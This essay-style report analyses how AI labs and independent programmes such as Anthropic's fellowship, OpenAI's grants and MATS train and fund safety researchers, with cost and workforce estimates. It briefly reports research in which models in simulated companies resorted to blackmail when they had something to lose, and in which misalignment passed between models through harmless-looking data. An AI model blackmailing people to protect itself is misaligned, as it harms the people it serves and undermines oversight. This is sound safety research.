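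Other omissions make the programme look more expensive than it is. The fellows produce research, some of which Anthropic might have paid for even if it hired none of them. If the average project is worth $125,000 to the company, the recruits cost it nothing extra. Anthropic also says that it has helped many more fellows into full-time safety jobs elsewhere. If that were another 20% of fellows, the cost per person entering a safety job would fall to about $230,000. This lower figure is the relevant one if the goal is to increase the number of safety researchers, rather than only to fill Anthropic's own vacancies.

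### Two projects

The best-known projects show what a newcomer can do in a few months better than the success rates do. One concerned subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. This matters because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. Developers can filter out harmful passages, but the fellows wanted to know whether a trait could still get through in data that looked harmless.

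The researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although its training data contained only numbers. Misalignment spread in the same way, and rigorously filtering the data did not prevent it.

The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, the model that developers start from before further training. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, a student with a different base model might have learned it too. Since such students did not, the trait is probably passed on through small statistical patterns that push a model towards the teacher only if both started from the same base model. A developer could lower the risk by using a teacher with a different base model, which would be much more reliable than searching the data for suspicious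 content.

Anthropic's April 2026 listing has Alex Cloud and Minh Le first among those who did the work, and lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. So the fellows appear to have played a leading role, although the listing does not show who thought of the research question.

Rumage says the other project, on agentic misalignment, came from the first cohort. It tested whether a model with access to a company's email would act against the company if the model had something to lose. This was the experiment described earlier, in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail.

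Models from several developers did this, so the cause probably isn't a mistake in one company's training. The results show that such behaviour is possible, which is useful to know before giving a model control of an email account. But the fellows built the simulations to put the models under pressure, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic presents the work as a "model organism", a controlled demonstration of a problem that researchers can then study.

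The fellows could do this kind of work with public tools, because testing a model's behaviour requires only sending it text and reading its replies. The hard part was designing a situation that would reveal something. That takes research taste, and it is again unclear how much of it came from the fellows and how much from their mentors.

Anthropic chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they are probably well above average. Still, at least some of the fellows' work seems to have been useful outside the fellowship. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says this became a key part of the safeguards it uses under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections for more dangerous models. Such adoption is stronger evidence of the training's quality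 than another paper would be. Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on software that partly traces the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. The software is public, so other researchers can use the method on any model it supports.

### Which fellows count as safety researchers

Until early 2026 the programme trained people only for safety and closely related security work. Anthropic had a separate listing for security fellows, with much the same requirements. In April it expanded the programme to five tracks and changed the stated aim from "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent" to "foster AI research and engineering talent".

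The table lists example projects in each track, with a judgement about whether they count as safety research in the sense used here.

| Track | Examples of projects | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Supervising models that outperform people; interpretability; studying deliberately misaligned models | Yes, with some doubt about AI welfare |
| AI security | Finding out whether AI agents can exploit flaws in financial software; testing controls on untrustworthy models | Mostly |
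| Machine-learning systems and performance | Simulating a processor; making open-source software run on more kinds of AI chip | Mostly not |
| Reinforcement learning | Improving algorithms and training data; building training tasks for general or safety-related skills | Depends on the project |
| Economics and societal impacts | Measuring effects on jobs; studying how people use Claude | Mostly not technical safety research |

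AI welfare is the one subject in the first track that may not count as alignment research. It concerns whether models have interests that people should respect, and a model could be well treated without being safe. It overlaps somewhat with alignment, since both require researchers to find out whether a model wants anything and, if so, what.

The security track includes dual-use work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, worked on AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown flaws. This warns defenders and gives them a way to find weaknesses first, but it also shows criminals that such attacks can pay. Measuring dangerous capabilities is nonetheless a standard part of safety research. Anthropic also lists the project under machine-learning systems, so its tracks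 overlap.

The reinforcement learning track is harder to classify because fellows with the same job title and pay could be doing either safety or capabilities research. One might build training tasks that teach a model to behave safely, while another might build tasks that improve Claude's abilities in the fellow's own area of expertise.

By the time USC Viterbi advertised the January 2027 cohort, the economics track had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, which focuses on economics and policy. Most of its suggested projects study AI's effects on society. That work may help governments respond to AI, but four months of studying labour statistics does not make someone an alignment researcher. One past project came close to alignment research, however, by testing the written specifications developers use to describe how their models should behave.

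The total number of fellows can be much larger than the number training in safety research. If Anthropic split 100 fellows evenly among its five tracks, 40 would be in safety and security, and perhaps eight of the 20 in reinforcement learning would choose safety projects. About 48 of the 100 would then be training in safety research. Anthropic does not say how its 200 fellows divide among the tracks, or whether that total includes every track. Most of the earlier fellows must have been in safety or security, because the other tracks did not exist yet.

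Applicants may also end up in a track they didn't plan to join. Anthropic asks for their preferences but by default considers them for every track. It looks especially for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks in the safety and security tracks, but doesn't list that motive among the special criteria for the other three. A programmer who applies because of a general interest in AI safety could therefore receive an offer to work on chips, and might accept it to get a start at the company. The programme, which began as a way into safety, would then help pay to train a capabilities researcher.

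The argument for the expansion is sensible. Safety teams need people who can run large computing systems, as Leike emphasised when he was at OpenAI, and one suggested project in the systems track is to build infrastructure for other fellows. Skills in reinforcement learning are also useful, since developers use it to train models to behave well. These fellows may do safety work later. But the same argument would apply to almost any good engineer at an AI company, so it makes more sense to count them when they start doing safety work.

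#### The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a separate fellowship for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, evidently to reach beyond its usual applicants. It runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027 and pays $100,000 to $167,000, roughly one and a half to two and a half times an ordinary fellow's stipend. Candidates need a doctorate or equivalent research experience and must already use Claude in their daily work. *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (Crawford, 2026) publicised the fellowship on The Faculty Lounge, a blog for law professors, twelve days before the deadline.

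According to Anthropic's job listing *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, fellows will help to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field". A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, and an economist modelling problems with known answers. Fellows will turn this material into tests and reinforcement learning environments for training models. Unlike most people on the Fellows Program, they will have access to Anthropic's internal evaluation tools.

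Most of this is better described as capabilities research, since its main purpose is to make Claude reason better about hard questions. It is connected to safety because some of these questions are about AI safety. Alignment researchers have to reason about matters they can't settle by experiment, such as what people would want from a system much smarter than they are. A model that could do this well might help them. People who hope to automate alignment research have a particular reason to want such a model, because it's hard to train a model on questions without an answer key.

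However, the same improvement would help a lawyer draft a contract or a consultant write a report, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to pay for it even if nobody worried about safety. A philosopher who spends four months improving Claude's legal and ethical reasoning and then returns to a university has not joined the safety workforce, though one who stays to work on the aims and values a model should have might well be part of it. It would be reasonable to count none of these fellows as safety researchers at the start, and to count individuals later based on the work they do.

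### A residency for senior people

The current Anthropic Residency is for established professors, founders and engineers from other technical subjects. Applications closed on 22 November 2026. An earlier programme of the same name, described in Anthropic's *Resident*, offered 6 to 12 months of mentoring to people who wanted to move into machine learning.

Residents choose a placement of six weeks, three months or six months. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-month placement costs it $175,000 to $250,000, excluding compute. That is roughly three to four times an ordinary fellow's stipend, though for a longer placement. A six-week resident receives about $40,000 to $58,000. For the UK residency, Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) lists a range of £265,000 to £375,000 a year. Applicants have a recruiter call, then a technical assessment, a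 research discussion and a reference check.

Each resident gets an Anthropic mentor, regular one-on-one meetings, a computing budget and time for private study. Potential mentors include the leads of three alignment teams: Ethan Perez, Sara Price and Evan Hubinger. Residents will use frontier models. The company prefers them to work in its San Francisco offices.

Anthropic justifies the residency by arguing that better models have changed which human skills are scarce. If a model can write most of the code for an experiment, the researcher's main contribution is deciding which experiment to run. Experienced professors and engineers have often spent decades making such decisions, and the residency aims to teach them enough about frontier AI to make them in a new field.

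This is plausible, but good judgement in physics may not transfer completely to alignment. A physicist knows which problems have wasted other physicists' time, but doesn't have that knowledge of a field with a much shorter history. Residents also have little chance at first to use the skill Anthropic wants them for, because they work on problems that its own researchers have outlined, although this is a reasonable way to start in an unfamiliar subject. Six weeks would probably be enough time for a professor to decide whether to change fields, but not to develop an independent research agenda.

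It is also uncertain how many residents will go into safety. Anthropic says it wants people who will work on making AI safe and beneficial, but its stated aim is for each resident to be able to continue in "AI research", at Anthropic or elsewhere, after the placement. The British listing describes the work as empirical safety research but also includes machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams. Counting the residents who work on safety will require sorting them by project, as with the fellows.

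The residency could be worth its high price if it produces supervisors, since fellowships for newcomers increase the demand for them. A former professor has usually supervised many doctoral students and might be ready to mentor fellows soon after learning the subject. If one joined Anthropic and took three fellows in each of two cohorts a year, the company could train six more people annually and, at the current conversion rate, would hire about two of them. Hiring another junior researcher would not add as much training capacity, at least for the first few years.

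## Funding and mentoring researchers outside the labs

Anthropic pays and supervises its fellows, so it can train only as many as its researchers have time to teach. A lab can also leave much of this work to others by funding research at universities and nonprofits, or by letting its staff mentor trainees in a programme that another organisation runs. Either way, the lab has less say over who the trainees are and what they study.

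### Grants and shared funds

OpenAI began training outsiders in 2018, though not specifically for safety. Its Scholars programme gave people from under-represented groups a stipend and a mentor while they studied deep learning. Its Fellows programme was a six-month apprenticeship for people moving into AI research from other fields.

In December 2023 OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million scheme for alignment research in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field.

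The scheme's effect on the number of researchers depends on how OpenAI divided the money, which was enough for 66 student fellowships or five of the largest grants. A fellowship adds an alignment researcher, at least for that year, if the student would otherwise have worked on something like image recognition. A $2 million grant to a nonprofit that already works on alignment might mostly pay for bigger experiments.

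Five months after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and it soon lost Leike, Sutskever and Burns, who had all contributed to the scheme. One advantage of grants is that a university that has received the money can keep working after the company reorganises. But the grantees lost their most obvious contacts at OpenAI, and perhaps their most likely future employers there. OpenAI does not seem to have published an account of what the grants produced, so it is hard to tell how many newcomers stayed in the field.

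Labs have also paid into funds that other organisations manage. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in late 2023 they and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had over $10 million, and one round attracted more than 100 proposals. Even if the four companies had supplied $10 million in equal shares without the philanthropies, each would have paid only $2.5 million.

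The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, is larger. Anthropic backed it from the start with computing resources, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits that the UK government valued at up to £5 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in February 2026, roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for its contribution. Google DeepMind is not listed as a funder, although one of its scientists sits on the advisory board.

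UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 projects. OpenAI said its money would let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. This spending comes closer to adding research that would not otherwise happen than most of what labs spend on safety staff, because these researchers had a plan and needed only the money, though some might have found another funder.

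More money might have supported more projects. Funding the 41 shortlisted applicants who got nothing would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size, though the reviewers presumably thought some of them weren't good enough.

The grants reach people whom a lab would struggle to hire. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect behaviour, will look at what AI systems should remember and what they should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Their research is dual-use because they will also check whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance.

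Established professors probably won't work on these projects full-time. A professor who spends a fifth of the week on alignment adds 0.2 full-time equivalents to the safety workforce. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who join the project could add more, and they are also more likely than the professor to build a career in alignment.

The main weakness of this kind of funding is that it runs out. In February 2026 UK AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. Its *Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A doctorate takes several years, so a professor with one grant and no clear prospect of another may be reluctant to take on a student in a new field.

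The amounts are also small by the industry's standards, and Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asked whether safety investment could keep pace with the industry's growth. The sums are larger relative to the cost of other ways of training researchers. At roughly $125,000 per person, OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for 60 places on Anthropic's fellowship, or 20 person-years of research. If each of the 12 projects employed two people for two years, the grant would fund 48 person-years.

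### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's newest programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, combines funding with mentoring. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July.

OpenAI's fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. They can work from home or at Constellation in Berkeley, where many of Anthropic's fellows work. By the end they should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They get credits for OpenAI's public API but no access to its internal systems. Like Anthropic, OpenAI values ability over credentials, and it invited applications from social scientists and specialists in privacy and cybersecurity as well as computer scientists.

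OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many fellows it would take. It called the programme a pilot, and Anthropic's pilot had 10 to 15 places, so OpenAI's cohort may well be small. In early December 2026 the fellows had two months left, and it was too soon to know what they would produce or where they would work next.

The shared workspace weakens the advantage a lab gets from seeing candidates early. Fellows from OpenAI and Anthropic may now work in the same building and hear about each other's projects. If an OpenAI fellow is outstanding, people connected with Anthropic could know by Christmas. This is good for the fellow and probably for the field, but it gives OpenAI less reason to pay for training if it only wants recruits.

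#### Can it replace in-house research?

OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after the New Yorker published the investigation in which members of the Superalignment team described their shortage of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) and Ronan Farrow, one of the investigation's two reporters, both pointed out the timing. The investigation also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its AGI-readiness team and that its tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. A sceptic could easily conclude that the fellowship was a public relations exercise.

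The timing is weak evidence for this. OpenAI needed an application form, a timetable and an arrangement with Constellation, which it can't have organised in a morning. But the reporters had already asked the company for interviews, so it knew an article was coming and could have timed its announcement in response. Even if it did, that would be very little evidence about whether the fellowship is any good.

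The more serious criticism is that outsiders can't do the job of an internal safety team. The Next Web pointed out that the fellowship has researchers work on safety from outside the company and does not rebuild what OpenAI had dissolved. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, added that researchers in such programmes typically have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI had not explained how it would use their findings in product decisions.

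Lab employees have a chance to stop a model's release that outside fellows lack. Suppose a fellow discovers that one of OpenAI's public models hides its mistakes on long tasks. The fellow can tell a mentor and publish a paper, but can't test the next model until OpenAI releases it. An employee with the same finding could test that model before its release and argue for a delay if the problem was still there. Being an employee does not guarantee influence, as the Superalignment team found when it asked for compute.

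There is also a good case for keeping some researchers outside the labs. Nobody knows whether today's main alignment methods will still work on much more capable systems, so it is useful for some people to start from different assumptions. OpenAI made this argument in February 2026, when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project and wanted the outside work to be "uncorrelated" with its own.

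The value of uncorrelated work is easy to show with numbers. If five groups try unrelated approaches and each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If five research groups rely on the same assumption, and it has a 50% chance of being false, there is at least a 50% chance that all five will fail. Researchers at one lab use the same models, read the same internal results and answer to the same managers, so they probably make similar mistakes. Adding a sixth group at the same lab would therefore help less than adding one elsewhere.

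This argument supports OpenAI's grant better than its fellowship. OpenAI had no say in which projects the Alignment Project chose, but it selects its own fellows, sets the priority areas and supplies the mentors. So a safety fellow has less independence than a grantee, and also has less access than an employee. Fellows get several months of supervision from an experienced researcher, so it seems fairest to judge the fellowship as a training programme, where the number of fellows who go on to do safety research matters more than whether their first papers affect OpenAI's products.

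### MATS

Independent programmes to train new safety researchers predate the labs' current fellowships, and MATS is the largest and best known of the technical ones. Its fellows work full-time on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, under a mentor from a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. After the main programme, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

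MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026, when it added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three. Its support has also become more generous. All the cohorts below include housing and meals.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks and $8,000 for others |

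A technical fellow in the winter cohort could spend about $44,000 on compute, more than three times the summer cohort's budget. The stipend is still well below the roughly $16,700 a month that Anthropic was paying its fellows in 2026.

MATS's summer 2024 cohort had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to its researcher profile *Satvik Golechha*. The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Three cohorts of that size each year would train about 360 people, compared with the 446 MATS trained in its first four years.

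#### What happens to the alumni

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded safety startups. The best evidence for the 80% figure is a 2024 alumni study, in which MATS found that 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. The response rate was 46%.

The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer surveys about it, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78% but well above 36%.

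MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It gave no response rate, but if it wrote to all 446 former fellows, about 28% replied. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part, and it treated the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

The newer survey's figures on employers are not reliable enough to use. According to the survey, all 18 respondents from one recent cohort worked at a frontier lab, and 94% of them worked at an AI safety organisation. These categories could overlap, since someone on a lab's safety team might fit both. But it isn't believable that every respondent worked at a lab, given how many alumni join nonprofits or start organisations. The survey may have counted looser connections than employment.

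Other sources don't settle which labs employ MATS alumni either. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 people from various fellowships, but leaves this question for other researchers to answer with the data. It also leaves them to find out what share of alumni are still in safety jobs one, two or three years later.

In the 2024 study, three MATS alumni chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the initial large-scale training of its models, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third was helping startups that aimed to improve safety, which may not count as capabilities work. MATS left two of the three out of its statistics because they replied late, but it still reported their jobs. The number is small, but it includes only alumni who chose to reply.

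It is also hard to know what MATS changed. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills was the most common answer, and the others outnumber it only when added together, so MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skills does not follow from these answers.

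A fellow who learns to do better research adds to what the field can do. But if a fellow gets a job because of a stronger résumé, another qualified applicant may have missed out on it, so the field may have gained nobody even though the fellow benefits just as much.

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, has said that the program focuses more on speeding up people's progress in alignment research than on converting people to the field, because producing a researcher takes a long time and many drop out along the way. One alumnus in the 2024 study thought that MATS had brought their career forward by more than six months and made the outcome somewhat better.

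MATS adds some research by bringing people into the field sooner, but it adds much more per person by bringing in those who would never have come. Suppose 96 of a cohort's 120 fellows go on to work in safety. If MATS brought each of the 96 into the field six months early, it added 48 years of research. If only 12 of them would have stayed out of the field without MATS, and each remains for five years, those 12 alone add 60 years. Nobody has measured how many fellows would have stayed out.

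The Astra Fellowship's results look similar to those of MATS. Constellation, which runs Astra, says over 80% of the first cohort now have full-time safety jobs, at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Astra lasts five months, compared with three for MATS, and pays $8,400 a month. Both programmes may get about 80% of their participants into safety jobs because they train them well, or because they select people who were already likely to succeed.

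### Why mentors limit growth

If 40 mentors take three fellows each, they can train only 120 people at a time, even if the number of applicants doubles the following year.

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every eighteen applicants. It used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short and then to score the rest on their research, technical and interpersonal skills. About 600 people, or five for each offer, went through to the mentors, who ranked those who had applied to work with them.

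MATS already has enough applicants, and higher stipends would attract more without giving mentors more time. In the 2024 study, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Stipends help people who couldn't otherwise afford three months without a salary, some of whom may be better researchers than those who could.

MATS's *Arthur Conmy* shows roughly how much time mentoring takes. Conmy, an interpretability researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, holds a one-hour group meeting each week, fairly often arranges extra meetings, and helps with research problems in between. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to work fast, so he looks for people who already do. He also interviews applicants whom Neel Nanda, another well-known interpretability researcher, doesn't have room for, so a popular mentor can run out of places even when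 there are openings elsewhere.

The number of mentors in a programme is only a rough guide to how much supervision it can offer. MATS grew from 40 mentors in 2024 to 100 in 2026, an increase of 150%, but the number of fellows rose by only a third. The average number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from 2.25 to 1.2. Perhaps more mentors now share fellows with a colleague, or newer mentors prefer to start with only one fellow. MATS may also have run out of money, desks or applicants whom mentors wanted.

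One solution is to use mentors' time better. MATS employs research managers, who keep projects on schedule and help fellows with problems that don't need an expert. In an earlier cohort, the median mentor reported accomplishing 10% more because of this support. If 40 mentors used all of that extra capacity to take on more fellows, they could take 132 instead of 120. This would help, but it would not keep up with applications for long.

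A third cohort each year also requires more time from existing mentors, unless MATS can find new ones. A mentor who spends five hours a week on fellows gives 120 hours a year to two 12-week programmes. Adding a 10-week programme raises that to 170.

Lending this time is still a bargain for a lab. If a mentor costs $600,000 a year, as assumed earlier, and works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $300. Sixty hours with three MATS fellows then costs the lab $18,000, or $6,000 per fellow. If the lab later hires one in ten of the fellows its staff have mentored, it has spent $60,000 in mentors' time on each recruit, compared with about $360,000 per recruit for Anthropic's own fellowship before counting any mentors' time. MATS pays for nearly everything else, and the lab still sees candidates at work before it hires them. Anthropic gets more for its money, since it can choose the projects and watch people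 for longer.

The same senior researchers are in demand for all these programmes, so adding up the places each one advertises may overstate how many people are being trained. An OpenAI researcher with three MATS fellows might supervise three OpenAI safety fellows instead. MATS would then lose the three places OpenAI gained, and the field would be training the same number of people as before. The new fellowship increases the total only if OpenAI finds mentors who would not otherwise have been teaching, or persuades existing ones to take on more fellows.

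Some programmes offer each participant less supervision. SPAR, which is mostly part-time and remote, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Larkin cites an estimate that part-time remote programmes accept close to 20% of applicants, compared with 3 to 10% for selective full-time ones. Such programmes probably suit people who want to find out whether they like research, but they seem less likely to produce researchers who can work independently.

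MATS is also trying to help researchers work without a mentor. It now has a residency of 6 to 24 months that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year to researchers with their own long-term plans. Its advisers include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Residents work largely independently, so they should need less of an adviser's time than fellows do, and some might be ready to supervise newcomers soon after the residency. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. If ten of them became mentors with three fellows each, they could train another 30 people at a time.

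### Do lab mentors narrow what newcomers study?

A fellow usually works on something close to the mentor's own research, so the choice of mentors affects what the next generation knows. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) examined this by collecting the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had advertised and labelling each by theme. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, thinks of each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will turn out to be worth knowing.

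Garg's findings begin with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a model do. The labs' large teams in this area may partly explain any concentration of projects there, but interpretability also suits beginners. A fellow can study a small, freely available model on a modest budget and often get a result within three months. University and nonprofit mentors have the same reasons to choose it.

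A count of advertised projects also doesn't show how many people work on them or how much time they spend. One MATS mentor might take four fellows and another only one, and MATS fellows work full-time while many SPAR participants do not. Testing whether labs narrow the field would require comparing projects under lab mentors with all other projects, preferably weighted by how many people work on each.

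The range of subjects outside the labs appears to be wide. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* lists mentors mostly from nonprofits, think tanks and universities, on subjects that include legal tests for AI systems, biological risks and what medium-sized countries should do about advanced AI. The Google DeepMind mentor on the list works on whether models' explanations of their answers are accurate. A mentor from the nonprofit FAR AI covers interpretability, which is slight evidence that labs are not the only reason the subject is popular.

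Some years ago, after an earlier cohort, MATS planned to move away from what it called a large "interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in AI governance. By 2026 it had tracks in policy, theory and computing infrastructure, and that autumn it added tracks in biosecurity and founding new organisations. Lab staff still mentor there, but fellows who don't want to study a lab's questions have plenty of alternatives, more than Anthropic's fellows have.

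Selection can narrow a programme even when the list of subjects is long. For the technical track that most resembles work at a lab, MATS in summer 2026 scored applicants with the formula

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the mentors they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist who scored 80 out of 100 for research skills but whose experience was distant would keep 48 of those points, which would lower their total by 16. To make up the difference, they would need to score about 46 points more than a rival in technical execution.

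This makes sense for a mentor who has twelve weeks and wants a finished paper. But it favours people who already resemble the mentors, which fits poorly with MATS's stated aim of finding talent that other programmes overlook.

Some questions may also be missing because no lab employee would want to supervise them. A newcomer might want to investigate whether labs have kept their promises about compute for safety. This would be useful, but a mentor at OpenAI would have obvious reasons to suggest something else. A university or nonprofit that isn't funded by the labs is a better place for it.

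Labs also influence newcomers through the papers they publish. One of SPAR's spring 2026 projects, under Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop it before it acts. SPAR says the project builds on agentic misalignment research that trainees in Anthropic's fellows program did under lab mentors.

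## Whether lab hiring adds researchers or moves them

A lab that hires 100 safety researchers may add fewer than 100 to the field. Some would have done safety research elsewhere, and the organisations they left or would have joined may not find replacements.

### Counting the net addition

A lab's net addition to the safety workforce is the number of people it hires, minus those who would have done safety work anyway, plus the newcomers who take the posts those people left or would have filled. It also includes anyone who enters the field because of the lab's example, such as a student who chooses alignment after seeing that there are jobs in it.

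In a hypothetical case, a lab hires 100 people, 50 of whom would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere. Newcomers fill 20 of the posts those 50 left or would have taken, and the other 30 stay empty. If the lab's example attracts nobody else, the net addition is

100 − 50 + 20 = 70

Subtracting the 30 empty posts from the 100 hires gives the same answer. Subtracting both the 50 people and the 30 posts would count part of the loss twice.

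The table changes one assumption at a time. When it changes the number of people who would have done safety work anyway, it still assumes that newcomers fill 40% of the posts those people would otherwise have held.

| Assumption | Net addition |
|---|---|
| Original example | 70 |
| Only 20 of the 100 would have done safety work anyway | 88 |
| 80 of the 100 would have done safety work anyway | 52 |
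| Newcomers fill none of the 50 posts | 50 |
| Newcomers fill 40 of the 50 posts | 90 |
| The lab's example draws in 15 other people | 85 |

If a lab recruits 100 researchers, 80 of whom would have done safety work anyway, and newcomers fill none of the posts those 80 would have held, the net addition is only 20. Whether other employers fill those posts matters much less if the lab recruits mostly from outside the field. If only 20 of the 100 would have done safety work anyway, the net addition is at least 80.

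When a lab hires a researcher from a nonprofit, the vacancy counts as filled only if the chain of replacements ends with someone new to the field. If the nonprofit hires a replacement from a university safety group, the vacancy moves to the university.

The count also doesn't measure experience. A nonprofit may lose a senior researcher who supervised three fellows and hire a newcomer who needs supervision. Its headcount stays the same, but it can train three fewer people.

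The calculation is different for someone deciding whether to accept a lab's offer, because the lab would probably hire another candidate if they declined. If a nonprofit researcher declines and the runner-up is new to the field, both posts are filled and the field gains a researcher. Accepting adds as many people only if the nonprofit replaces them with a newcomer. The researcher might still do more good by moving, but only because of what they can do at the lab.

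### Evidence of transfers

The public evidence on how many researchers labs hire from other safety employers is anecdotal, and there seems to be no published count. No organisation that lost staff seems to have said publicly how long it took to replace them.

Three people who had worked on Open Philanthropy's investigations of advanced AI took new jobs in 2025, but only one of them went to a lab. Tom Davidson left for Forethought, a research nonprofit, early in the year, and Lukas Finnveden left for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, that summer. Carlsmith, who mentioned both moves when he announced his own, went to Anthropic in the autumn.

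Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and later joined Anthropic. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that Carnegie's network was well outside his usual one. A count based only on each hire's previous job would record a loss for Carnegie but not for Open Philanthropy.

Labs have an advantage in pay. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. UK AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but this would bring the total to at most about $250,000, even if the whole £145,000 were base salary. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. This is one person's estimate, but The Next Web also wrote in August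 2026 that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab.

The institute also had to change how it recruited. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, credited the Civil Service Commission with helping it design a process that would let it compete for specialists in demand worldwide, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

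Some researchers do choose the lower salary. The Star reports that many of the AI Security Institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team. In a post that the institute published in October 2024, a former safety lead at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote that he expected to have much more impact there than on a lab's safety team, because technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of senior people than the rest of safety. All but one of the many people he consulted agreed with the choice. But some staff call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

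Universities have lost many AI researchers to industry, and funding may be part of the reason. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Most of the people who moved had not worked on safety, so any of them who took safety jobs at labs were new to the field.

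Universities may still be losing the people most likely to start safety groups. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs. When a professor leaves, there are also fewer places for future doctoral students, a loss not included in a count of researchers who moved.

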